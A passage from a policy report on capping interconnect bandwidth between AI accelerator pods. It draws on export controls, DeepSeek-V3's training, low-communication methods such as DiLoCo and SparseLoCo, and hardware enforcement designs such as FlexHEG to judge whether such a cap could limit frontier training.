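The Bureau also added a second measure, performance density, which relates a chip's processing score to its area. Chips with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if their density was 5.92 or more, and a lower tier covered some less dense chips. The Bureau reasoned that buyers could otherwise get the same power from more, smaller chips. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called these "chiplet workarounds". One manufacturer had already designed a product to fit just under a threshold, and regulators were trying to prevent another such design.

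When a commenter asked how to calculate the aggregate transfer rate, the Bureau replied that it was retaining that parameter, but the new control paragraphs in the same document contain no transfer rate. Exporters had to follow the control paragraphs.

The Bureau had concluded that a moderate cut in link speed made too little difference to training. It had not given up on the broader idea, as shown by the request for comments in the same 2023 rule, which RAND's Fixed Set paper appears to answer. The rules have since changed again. In January 2026, the Bureau began considering licences for China case by case for the H200, a later relative of the H100 (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*).

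### How DeepSeek trained on slower links

Export rules do not affect chips that have already arrived. In December 2024, more than a year after the revision, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described a training run on 2,048 H800s. The chips were grouped in nodes of eight, connected by NVLink within each node and by InfiniBand between nodes.

NVLink gave each of DeepSeek's chips 400 gigabytes per second in total, or 200 in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160 in practice. Between nodes, each chip had 50 gigabytes per second, the same as in Nvidia's standard H100 server. Zhao and colleagues present the network cards that provided this speed as compensation for the slower NVLink, but the cards only made DeepSeek's network between nodes as fast as an American developer's would have been. The rule made that network less of a bottleneck relative to NVLink, since it was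 four times slower than NVLink instead of nine times slower, as in the H100 server.

DeepSeek adapted both its software and the model. Large models are commonly trained with tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer across several chips, which must then exchange partial results at every layer. Zhao and colleagues avoided this method in training because it was inefficient over the slower NVLink. Instead, they divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight nodes.

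Each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from, 32 on each node, and every token goes to eight of them (plus one that all tokens share). If the eight experts were on eight different nodes, a token's data would cross InfiniBand eight times. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek designed the model to send each token to at most four nodes. The model scores every expert on how well it suits the token, adds up the best scores on each node, and picks the token's experts from the four nodes with the highest totals. The data crosses InfiniBand once for each node, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips within the node. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic, but a token may miss an expert that would have suited it better.

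DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic. Even so, communication between nodes took about as long as the calculations. The engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe that lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while exchanging data for another. This hid most of the delay, but DeepSeek still reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, about 15% (own arithmetic), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

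Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours in total. The main run used 2.664 million of them and lasted less than two months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. This widely quoted figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that the chips achieved about 44% of their theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers. This figure somewhat overstates the system's efficiency, because much of the work used 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast. More importantly, DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s, so nobody outside the company can say how much the slower NVLink reduced performance.

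DeepSeek would probably have wanted most of the savings from these inventions even without the export rule, though avoiding tensor parallelism is the clearest response to it. The four-node limit mainly reduces InfiniBand traffic, which the rule did not restrict, and DeepSeek's previous model had a similar limit. The reserved processing units spend much of their time passing data between InfiniBand and NVLink, which are separate networks in an H100 cluster too.

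### A mild limit in a different place

The H800 was a poor test of the limits that researchers now propose, although DeepSeek's success with it is sometimes taken as evidence that limits on links do not work. Each of DeepSeek's chips could send 50 gigabytes per second to other nodes. Lucid Computing's cap, the loosest of the proposals, would leave each chip in a 72-chip rack with 1.7 megabytes per second, nearly 29,000 times less (own arithmetic).

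DeepSeek's own figures show that its method would be far too slow under such a cap. It split 2,048 chips into 16 stages of 128, the pod size that Scher and Thiergart suggest. If each stage filled one pod, all the traffic between experts would stay inside, but the stage would still have to send 7,168 numbers per token to the next pod. A training step covers about 63 million tokens, so at two bytes per number each pod would send out roughly 900 gigabytes before the model began to calculate its gradient. That would take two hours at 125 megabytes per second and more than ten days at 1 megabyte per second (own arithmetic), whereas DeepSeek's real steps took 20 seconds. To train under such a cap, DeepSeek would have needed methods that synchronise far less often, which V3 did not use.

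The number of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than the speed of their links. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could in theory have connected 16,384 accelerators, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. Based on their estimate of the work per token, V3's main training run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, around 270 times fewer than the 10^27 in Lucid Computing's example of a frontier run (own arithmetic). V3 was a very good model for its time and cost, but its success doesn't show whether H800-style links would have hindered a run hundreds of times larger.

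Slowing the links inside a node would also slow inference, which the cap is meant to spare. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like V3 could generate at most about 67 tokens per second for each user if it had to pass tokens between its experts over 400-gigabit InfiniBand. The limit would be around 1,200 on the GB200 NVL72, which has much faster links. Both figures are theoretical, but they support keeping full speed inside the pod and putting the cap at its edge. DeepSeek would still have had to change its service, because the technical report describes a minimum of 320 accelerators for generating text, far more than a 128-chip pod contains.

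The lesson that carries over best is that companies can adapt to a limit they know in advance. Nvidia redesigned its product around the cap on link speed, and DeepSeek redesigned its training. A regulator who set a cap by measuring today's training traffic would probably set it too high, because the next models would be designed to need less. Developers could prepare without a forbidden cluster by testing ways of working under a pod cap on small models. DeepSeek tests each new technique on small models before using it in a full run, and tried its 8-bit training on models of 16 and 230 billion weights first.

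## Could a dangerous model still be trained with the limit in force?

A developer could still train a dangerous model with the limit in force, although probably not one at the frontier. Even if the cap holds and nobody tampers with it, a developer can spread a training run over many pods by using methods that exchange data far less often, or train a smaller model inside a single pod, where the cap has no effect. One rack of 72 accelerators can do more computing in four months than the largest documented training run over the internet used.

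### How DiLoCo works

The best-known way to train with little communication is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training one shared model on many separate machines. It works in rounds:

1. Every worker, meaning a group of chips with fast links among themselves, starts with the same copy of the model.
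2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for several hundred ordinary steps, without contacting the others. These inner steps use AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule that turns a gradient into a change of the weights).
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The workers exchange these differences and average them.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared starting copy, and all workers begin the next round from the result.

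The update in the last two steps is:

new shared weights = OuterOpt(old shared weights, average of (old shared weights − each worker's weights))

The difference that a worker sends has one number for every weight, just like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before, but with 500 inner steps there are 500 times fewer exchanges. Plain averaging did poorly as the outer optimiser. Douillard and colleagues got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so the model keeps moving in directions on which successive rounds agree.

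The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 400 million weights. In the main test, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights to a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Conventional training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30. A conventional run with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. When the workers communicated every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

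DiLoCo seems to work better for larger models, which would make the cap less effective. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared it with conventional training at many model sizes, with an exchange every 30 steps. With eight workers, the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) was 3.9% higher than in conventional training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. With two workers, the loss for the larger model was slightly lower than in conventional training. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion weights, and DiLoCo again had a lower loss, as their formulas had predicted.

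However, the penalty grows with the number of workers, and a small percentage difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computing. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates from the same data that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that pattern continued to 10,000 workers, far more than anyone seems to have tried, a run would need six times as much computing as a conventional run of the same quality.

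### Sending less at each exchange

Later versions of DiLoCo also shrink the exchanges or spread them out. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), the workers synchronise a few layers at a time, in rotation, instead of the whole model at once. They keep training during an exchange and merge the result a little later. They also send 4 bits per weight instead of 32.

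A model with a billion weights, trained this way on 250 billion tokens, reached a loss of 2.45, the same as when it was trained conventionally, but the workers exchanged 400 times fewer bits. The researchers estimate that training it over a link of 1 gigabit per second would take 8.75 hours, against 1,097 hours for conventional training. Their main experiments used only two workers, so the results provide little evidence about the penalty for using many.

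Under a tight cap, the rotation and the overlap help less than the compression, because they reduce the peak speed needed and hide some of the waiting but don't reduce the amount of data that has to cross the link. The 2025 paper recommends an overlap of at most five steps, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that this gained almost nothing at low bandwidth. When its researchers rebuilt the overlap without the other two changes, training broke down after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the original paper's settings. They suspect that rotating through the layers is what keeps the method stable. The test was small, but it shows that these techniques don't always work when separated and recombined.

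SparseLoCo, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used in *Covenant-72B* to train a model with 72 billion weights, compresses updates the most. Each worker divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, which averages 0.22 bits per weight (own arithmetic), about 146 times less than a 32-bit update. The worker stores the remainder and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes to a weight that keep going in the same direction build up until they are large enough to send.

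Covenant's workers exchanged updates every 30 steps and cut their traffic about 2,200-fold compared with sending two bytes per weight at every step (own arithmetic). Scher and Thiergart assumed a 10,000-fold cut when they chose their cap of 125 kilobytes per second, so they left some room for progress, but only a factor of four or five. That margin may not last long. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) raised the compression assumed in a simulator of such runs from 16-fold to 150-fold after Covenant's results came out.

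### What developers have trained this way

Covenant-72B is the largest run of its kind so far, according to the people who trained it. Participants with at least eight B200 accelerators each could join or leave freely over the internet, and the system combined the work of up to 20 of them at a time. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues put the link speeds at no more than 110 megabits per second for sending and 500 for receiving.

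The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A compressed update for this model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take nearly two and a half minutes to send at 110 megabits per second (own arithmetic), and each participant also had to download everyone else's updates. Perhaps many participants had faster connections. The model is public, so its quality is easier to judge.

The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, it scored 80.6% against Llama 2's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Matching Llama 2, a 2023 model, also doesn't make a model dangerous in 2026.

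Earlier runs were smaller or less successful. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps on up to 112 H100s. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from Nous Research, scored only 24.2% on MMLU when Lidin and colleagues tested it, about the same as guessing among four answers. Its developers used a different method that communicates at every step, so the poor score is not evidence against DiLoCo.

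By the end of 2025, the largest such runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, which Epoch AI put at about a thousandth of the compute used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their size had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

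A large AI company under an interconnect limit would not have this difficulty, because it would already own the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that split a run among their own distant clusters from communities that pool machines over the internet. The small size of the community runs is therefore weak evidence that the limit would work. Closer to the company case, Google DeepMind (2026) reports training across separate facilities more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. It used Decoupled DiLoCo, a version of DiLoCo in which workers don't have to wait for one another.

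Distance is only a small obstacle for a company that can buy fast links. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. A cap would rule out that plan and leave the company with the low-communication methods.

### How long an exchange takes under the cap

The next table shows how long a pod would need to send one update for a model with 8 billion weights, a common size in small experiments, and for one with 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek-V3. The encoding that uses 0.22 bits per weight is Covenant's. All the times are this report's own calculations.

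| Weights and encoding | Size of update | At 1 MB/s | At 10 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 2 bytes each | 16 GB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8 billion, 4 bits each | 4 GB | 67 minutes | 7 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 8 billion, 0.22 bits each | 0.22 GB | 3.6 minutes | 22 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 671 billion, 2 bytes each | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 37 hours | 3 hours |
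| 671 billion, 4 bits each | 336 GB | 3.9 days | 9.3 hours | 45 minutes |
| 671 billion, 0.22 bits each | 18 GB | 5.1 hours | 31 minutes | 2.4 minutes |

The total transfer time depends on the number of exchanges. By Epoch AI's count, DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps. A developer who synchronised every 500 steps, as in the original DiLoCo experiments, would need about 470 exchanges. At 1 megabyte per second, these would take a total of 20 years at two bytes per weight, five years at 4 bits per weight, or about 100 days with Covenant's compression (own arithmetic).

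A hundred days is not a prohibitive delay, which should worry anyone who would set the cap at 1 megabyte per second. But the figure is optimistic for the developer, because it assumes 500 steps between exchanges. Covenant's workers synchronised every 30 steps, and at that rate the exchanges would take more than four and a half years. Neither Covenant nor the DiLoCo papers combined 500 inner steps with such heavy compression, let alone on a model of this size. The calculation also leaves out incoming data. In Covenant's design every worker downloads the updates of all the others, so with ten pods each would receive nine times as much data as it sent. If the same cap applied in both directions, the 100 days would become about two and a half years. Conventional averaging avoids this growth by combining updates along the way, but that is awkward with sparse updates because each worker picks different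 weights to send.

Scher and Thiergart's cap is eight times tighter, so the optimistic 100 days would become more than two years. But at Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes per second, even the 4-bit exchanges would take only about two weeks in total (own arithmetic). That cap alone would do little to hinder low-communication training, so Lucid Computing's design would have to rely on its memory limits and random router.

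All of this assumes that a pod can hold the whole model and everything else needed to train it. Developers can also split a model's layers among distant machines, as DeepSeek did among its nodes. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis compresses the traffic between machines up to 100-fold and has trained an 8-billion-weight model this way. Even with this compression, splitting the layers would not help much here, because the results have to cross the link at every step. Each of DeepSeek-V3's stages would have had to send roughly 900 gigabytes per step to the next pod. Compressed 100-fold, that is 9 gigabytes, which would still take two and a half hours to send at 1 megabyte per second (own arithmetic).

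### What a slow run would cost

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, built the simulator to find out whether someone could train a large model on many small, unregistered sites with ordinary internet connections. Each site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, and the run may last about two years. A data centre full of capped pods is a different setting, but the same kinds of loss occur in both. Rahman multiplies them:

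useful computing = raw computing × factor for rare exchanges × factor for compression × factor for averaging many copies

There is a fourth factor if the developer splits the model among sites. The first two factors are close to one, since infrequent exchanges waste about 2–10% of the computing and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies usually wastes the most, leaving between 15% and 90% of the computing useful. Overall, about 80% of a run's computing is useful on two sites, 37% on 34 sites, and 15% on 625 sites.

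The cost depends heavily on the connection speed. For a training run of 10^25 operations, Rahman estimates that the hardware would cost $12.9 million at 1 gigabit per second, $30.7 million at 100 megabits, $118.6 million at 30 megabits and $2.79 billion at 10 megabits. The fastest of these speeds is Lucid Computing's cap, and the slowest is the top of the range that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as a default. At 100 megabits the run costs about three times as much as in a normal data centre, so at 10 megabits it would cost around 270 times as much (own arithmetic). It would probably cost less with rack-sized pods, because a run on larger pods needs fewer copies of the model.

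These are extrapolations, because the experiments behind the main factors used models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies, while some simulated runs have 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it well established that distributed runs could pass the legal thresholds, but is much less certain what they would cost above 10^26 operations. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on, which at the largest sizes means tens of trillions of tokens.

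Rahman's paper concludes that such runs could produce models "as capable as current frontier models", but its own results support this only weakly. Each small site can hold only a model of limited size, so a very large run has to overtrain that model, using far more text than is efficient. A run with as much computing as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, would cost $2.32 billion and yield a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Rahman calls this quality adjustment too pessimistic for moderate overtraining, because developers often overtrain on purpose to make their models cheaper to run. But the overtraining in this run is not moderate, since it uses 31 times more text per weight than is efficient.

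### Training inside one pod

There is no cap inside a pod, so training there is limited only by the number of chips, their speed and memory, and how long the developer is willing to wait. The table uses the 16-bit speeds that Rahman lists for several products and assumes that training achieves 40% of them. The calculations are this report's own and count four months as 120 days.

| Pod | Accelerators | Operations in four months | Time to reach 10^25 |
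|---|---|---|---|
| Group of H100s | 16 | 6.6 × 10^22 | 50 years |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 4.9 years |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 9.6 × 10^23 | 3.4 years |
| Nvidia DGX H100 SuperPOD | 256 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.1 years |
| Google TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 70 days |

Rahman gives a figure of 4.8 × 10^23 operations for training Covenant-72B. A single Nvidia rack with no outside link could perform that many in less than three months. Lucid Computing's appendix assumes that the rack trains more than four times as fast as in the table, presumably by using lower-precision arithmetic. At that speed, the rack would perform 3 × 10^24 operations in four months, close to the 3.3 × 10^24 that Rahman gives for DeepSeek-V3.

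Memory would not be a constraint. A common rule of thumb, which Charles and colleagues also use, is to train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. By that rule, four months on the rack would be enough to train a model with 75 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens. At 12 bytes per weight, the weights and optimiser state would take up about 0.9 of the rack's 13.8 terabytes of memory (own arithmetic).

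Google's pod could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over two months. It could match Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) in about five months, Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25) in about nine and GPT-5 in about fifteen. A pod of the same size with chips as fast as those in Nvidia's rack could exceed the GPT-5 figure in four months (own arithmetic). Letting manufacturers define the pod would therefore leave Google's hardware with no useful limit.

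Even a limit of one 72-chip rack is too high to prevent some training runs of concern. The US executive order of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a rack reaches that in 18 days. A draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban ordinary training runs above 10^24 operations, which one rack could exceed in six months, and fine-tuning above 10^23, which would take it 18 days (own arithmetic). The draft therefore requires registration for any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI has since extended this to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, because a site with many older, high-memory chips can hold a much larger model than its computing speed would lead one to expect. Rahman estimates that the memory rule would make an illicit run of 10^25 operations about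 50% more expensive.

A single rack is still far too small to train a frontier model. GPT-5's estimated compute is about 100 times what the rack does in four months, and Lucid Computing's example of a frontier run, 10^27 operations, is about 1,500 times what the rack does in that period. If the penalty for using many workers grows as Epoch AI suggests, finishing the larger run in four months would take nearly 9,000 capped racks (about 630,000 accelerators) instead of 1,500, before counting the time for exchanges between them (own arithmetic).

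### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is much easier to do under the cap than ordinary training. When developers use it to teach language models to reason, the model generates many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI explains that generating the attempts takes more chip time than calculating the updates. Generating them is inference, and the pods that do it send out only text. These pods can also use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for each new one.

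Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model based on an existing one with 32 billion weights, in this way. More than 800 nodes contributed attempts, and the machines that generated them did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Under a cap, the difficult part would be sending out the updated weights. Sending 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes almost 18 hours at 1 megabyte per second, which allows about 160 new versions in four months. DeepSeek-V3 at one byte per weight would get about 15 (own arithmetic). The cap therefore slows reinforcement learning on large models across several pods, but not when the developer generates the attempts and updates the model in the same pod.

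Fine-tuning a small set of weights, as LoRA does, avoids even the first problem. The LoRA file for a 70-billion-weight model takes 23 minutes to cross a cap of 1 megabyte per second, so a pod could send one out about 60 times a day (own arithmetic). That would be enough for pods to share improvements regularly, if LoRA can teach the model what the developer wants. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name reinforcement learning and LoRA as possible gaps and leave them to future work. They also want someone to check whether LoRA could work for training from scratch, since that would remove much of the difference in traffic that the cap depends on.

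Neither they nor Rahman estimates how much of the danger in 2026 comes from runs like these, but it is probably a large share. A company that already has a frontier model has paid for the expensive part, and the cap does not take the model away. Rahman considers it relatively easy to improve an existing large model's reasoning and coding by fine-tuning. A group that downloads a strong open model starts from nearly as good a position. The cap would therefore do more to delay the next generation of base models than to stop people from making current ones more capable, and it would do little about the risk that today's models already pose.

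### Longer runs and better algorithms

A developer can also accept a slower run and wait. Today there is little point in waiting long, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth doing:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

At current rates, the longest worthwhile training run is about four and a half months. A strict international agreement would make slow training more worthwhile by reducing all three rates. With the rates Rahman assumes for that case, the limit rises to 740 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin are not very concerned about longer runs, because a reasonable cap would slow training about 100-fold. Their argument is convincing if the cap slows training that much. But if it slowed training only ninefold, like the cap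 that lets a 72-chip rack serve text at full speed, a two-month run would take 18 months.

Better algorithms weaken the limit even if nobody trains for longer. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that pace, in about two and a half years a four-month run on one rack will achieve what takes 10^25 operations today. If an agreement slowed the improvement to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, that would take nearly seven years (own arithmetic).

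*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that experts meet regularly to revise such thresholds, and lower them when a model reaches a given level of ability with less computing than before. An interconnect limit would need the same revisions, but they would be harder because the regulator would have two numbers to adjust, the speed between pods and the size of each pod. Lowering the speed would counter better compression but would not affect training inside a pod. To limit that training, the regulator would have to make the pods smaller, and every reduction would make large models more expensive to serve.

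## Where in a data centre could software impose the limit?

Limits on the size of each pod and the speed between pods could be enforced by anything from a program on the server to a separate device on the cable that leaves the pod. A program on the server is quick to install but easy for the owner to remove, while a rule inside the accelerator needs the manufacturer's help and perhaps a new chip. The network card and the cable at the pod's edge look like the most practical places to enforce the limits.

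Data can usually leave a pod by several routes. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the second of three reports on building rules into AI hardware, describes the layout of Nvidia's GB200 rack, which holds 72 accelerators. The accelerators exchange data over NVLink, through switches in the same rack. Each accelerator also has a network card for the "backend" network, which joins racks into a cluster. A separate "frontend" network leads to the internet and to storage, and a third network lets technicians monitor the machines. If a limit covered only the backend, gradients could leave through the frontend instead.

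| Place | Traffic it handles | What it could block | Who controls it | Adding it to installed machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on the server | Data that passes through the server's own processor | Jobs that span several pods | The owner | Easy |
| Accelerator's driver | Commands and transfers between the server and its accelerators | Direct transfers to other devices | The chip maker writes it and the owner installs it | Easy, by update |
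| Accelerator's firmware | All data entering or leaving the chip | Any of the chip's ports | The chip maker, who signs it | By update, if the chip has suitable circuits |
| NIC or DPU | Data to and from other servers, except over NVLink | Connections, or data above a set speed | The card's maker and the owner | By update or by replacing the card |
| Switches and their management software | Data between the servers connected to them | Ports, routes, or data above a set speed | The owner | By changing settings |
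| Device at the pod's edge | Everything on its cable | Data above a set speed | The regulator, or both sides of an agreement | By rewiring the pod |

### On the server and the accelerator

A program on the server would be the quickest to write. O'Gara and colleagues list three existing Nvidia tools that give operators detailed information about a cluster: NCCL, which handles communication among GPUs during training; UFM, which manages the network; and DCGM, which manages the GPUs. A program with this information could refuse to start a job on more than one pod. However, it is unclear whether a government could make such tools binding without leaving easy ways around them. The program would also miss much of the relevant traffic, because network cards in a training cluster typically read the accelerators' memory directly, without passing gradients through the server's processor.

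Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a record of the software running inside it. Petrie and Aarne point out that the signed record can show which program an operator ran but cannot stop the operator from running a different one.

The driver has more control, because it sets up the accelerator's work and its transfers to other devices. In 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects data while the chip is using it, already blocked other companies' devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. A similar block could keep network cards from fetching gradients directly. The data would have to take a slower route through the server's processor, where a program could count it. An ordinary update could add this block to installed machines, but the owner could go back to the old driver.

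Firmware on the accelerator is much harder to replace. Secure Boot rejects firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and chips with rollback protection also reject versions older than the one on record, so an owner could not simply restore an earlier version without the cap. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small processors, at least one of which has access to everything on the chip. Ansari adds that the H100 already has counters for the data crossing NVLink and PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and the rest of its server. New firmware could slow the links once those counts exceeded an allowance. Ansari considers the existing counters the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

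Firmware can count the data leaving through a port, but it can't easily determine where that data goes. The PCIe connection might carry a reply to a user, a backup, or a gradient for the next rack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that if the cap applied only to NVLink, data could reach other accelerators through the server's processor, though more slowly. A firmware limit therefore has to cover every port and needs a way to identify the device at the other end.

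### On the network

The network card handles all traffic between an accelerator and the scale-out network, and modern cards have their own processors and encryption circuits. The rules on a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable type of network card, can stay in force even if the owner reinstalls all the software on the server. Amazon already uses its Nitro cards to isolate the virtual machines on a server from one another. It also puts its own network cards in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which shows that the card can change without a new accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising component for outsiders to modify, but they expect resistance over cost, since the largest cloud companies have their own systems for forming clusters and encrypting traffic.

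Each card handles only its own traffic, so capping a whole pod takes some coordination. If 72 cards each enforced an equal share of the cap, much of the pod's allowance would go unused whenever traffic was uneven. The cards could instead share a running total of the pod's traffic. A pod that holds a whole model doesn't need the backend to serve users, so a simpler option would be to disconnect the backend cards and cap only the frontend.

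A switch carries traffic for many servers, so the regulator has fewer devices to deal with. Its management software can divide servers into separate networks or limit the speed of a port, but the owner normally controls those settings. Switches can identify only the devices plugged directly into them, so applying a limit to a pod requires software with a map of the whole network. Data centres have different layouts and buy equipment from different suppliers, so it is unclear whether one system could cover them all.

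Google's TPU clusters show that software can set how many chips are linked together at large scale. In several generations, software configures optical switches to join blocks of TPUs into a group that fits the job. Google does this for its own convenience and can undo it at any time, so the clusters are a precedent for the mechanism but not for a binding limit.

A separate device on the pod's outgoing cable would be the simplest to check. It only has to count bytes and hold back any above the limit, so it works on encrypted data and needs no information about the accelerators. Lucid Computing suggests installing two devices in series if two rival parties each want to supply their own. Neither side could then raise the limit alone, because the lower limit would apply. But data that leaves by another cable or by radio would bypass both devices, so someone has to inspect the machines for hidden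 connections.

### Accelerators that check each other's identity

Petrie and Aarne call their design FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their report. The design equips an accelerator with a small "guarantee processor", which applies the rules, and an enclosure that protects it from tampering. For existing machines, they recommend a version in which the guarantee processor is part of the network card, where it can monitor and block whatever passes between the accelerator and the scale-out network.

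Before a job starts, the devices set up encrypted connections in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others, using a unique identifier for each.
2. The guarantee processor on each device makes a list of the devices it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains a public key for each of them, either from a table stored on the device or from an outside authority. The authority can refuse, or can approve the connection with a limit on its speed or duration.
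4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the approved keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

An unapproved device might still receive the data, but it could not read the data without the session key. The encryption therefore keeps the device out of a training run even if a fast cable connects it to the other devices.

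The third step determines whether the design limits the size of a cluster. A key from the local table only shows that the other device is genuine, so an owner with 100,000 genuine devices could link them all. To stop that, the authority has to withhold approval or the guarantee processors have to count their partners. Using an authority also reduces public-key cryptography in very large clusters. But the operator then has to disclose the layout of every cluster before starting work, which many companies would dislike.

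If encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, as Petrie and Aarne estimate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would require the equivalent of about 3% of the chip's computing power. They guess that a cost increase of around 5% might be acceptable if regulation required it, and 1–2% otherwise. A limit at the network card would add less cost, since the card already has encryption circuits. The H100 has encryption circuits for PCIe but would probably need new ones for NVLink. O'Gara and colleagues say future chips may include these anyway, because developers want to protect their models from theft while the models run on many GPUs.

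Some clusters use switches that perform calculations on the data passing through them, such as adding up gradients. The switches can't do this with encrypted data, so they would need keys and guarantee processors too. Another difficulty is that each device uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. An attacker who broke into one device could then read or forge messages from every device that sends data to it.

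### A cap that regulators can change

*Interim Report*, an earlier report on FlexHEG by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), describes how the chips themselves could limit cluster size. By default, each chip exchanges data with others only at very low speed. To use several together, the operator gives them a list of members, and each chip checks that the others have the same list. If they do, and the group's total computing speed is below a cap, the chips open fast links to one another. All traffic outside the group stays slow.

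The cap applies to computing speed, so it remains meaningful when new chips replace old ones. A cap equal to the speed of 16 H100s would allow only seven of the accelerators in a GB200 rack, based on the speeds in Rahman's paper on distributed training (own arithmetic).

The interim report also suggests some exceptions. The speed limit on outside traffic could be an average over several days, so that an operator could move data quickly at the beginning and end of a job. A pod could send out a backup at full speed if no other pod could decrypt it. This would partly solve the loading problem, since the pod could recover its model quickly after a crash, but a new model would still have to arrive under the cap. A regulator could also sign a trusted program, such as one that runs a model known to be safe, and lift the limit for chips running it. This exception would be harder to enforce, because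 the guarantee processor would have to verify which program the accelerator was running, not just count bytes.

To change the cap, regulators would issue a signed update. The devices could require signatures from several parties, say five out of seven governments, so that no government could tighten or lift the limit alone. A device would check each signature against its list of authorised signers and accept the update only if enough different signers had approved it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within an agreed range could require fewer signatures than rewriting the rules. A regulator could then adjust the speed a cap allows fairly easily, without gaining the power to impose a different restriction.

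An owner would have little reason to install an update that tightened the cap. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose licences that expire. The accelerator stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence, and each licence works only with a specified version of the rules or a later one. Ansari reports that RAND compared a similar scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that uses licences to unlock hardware features. Operators who keep their machines off the internet could receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction.

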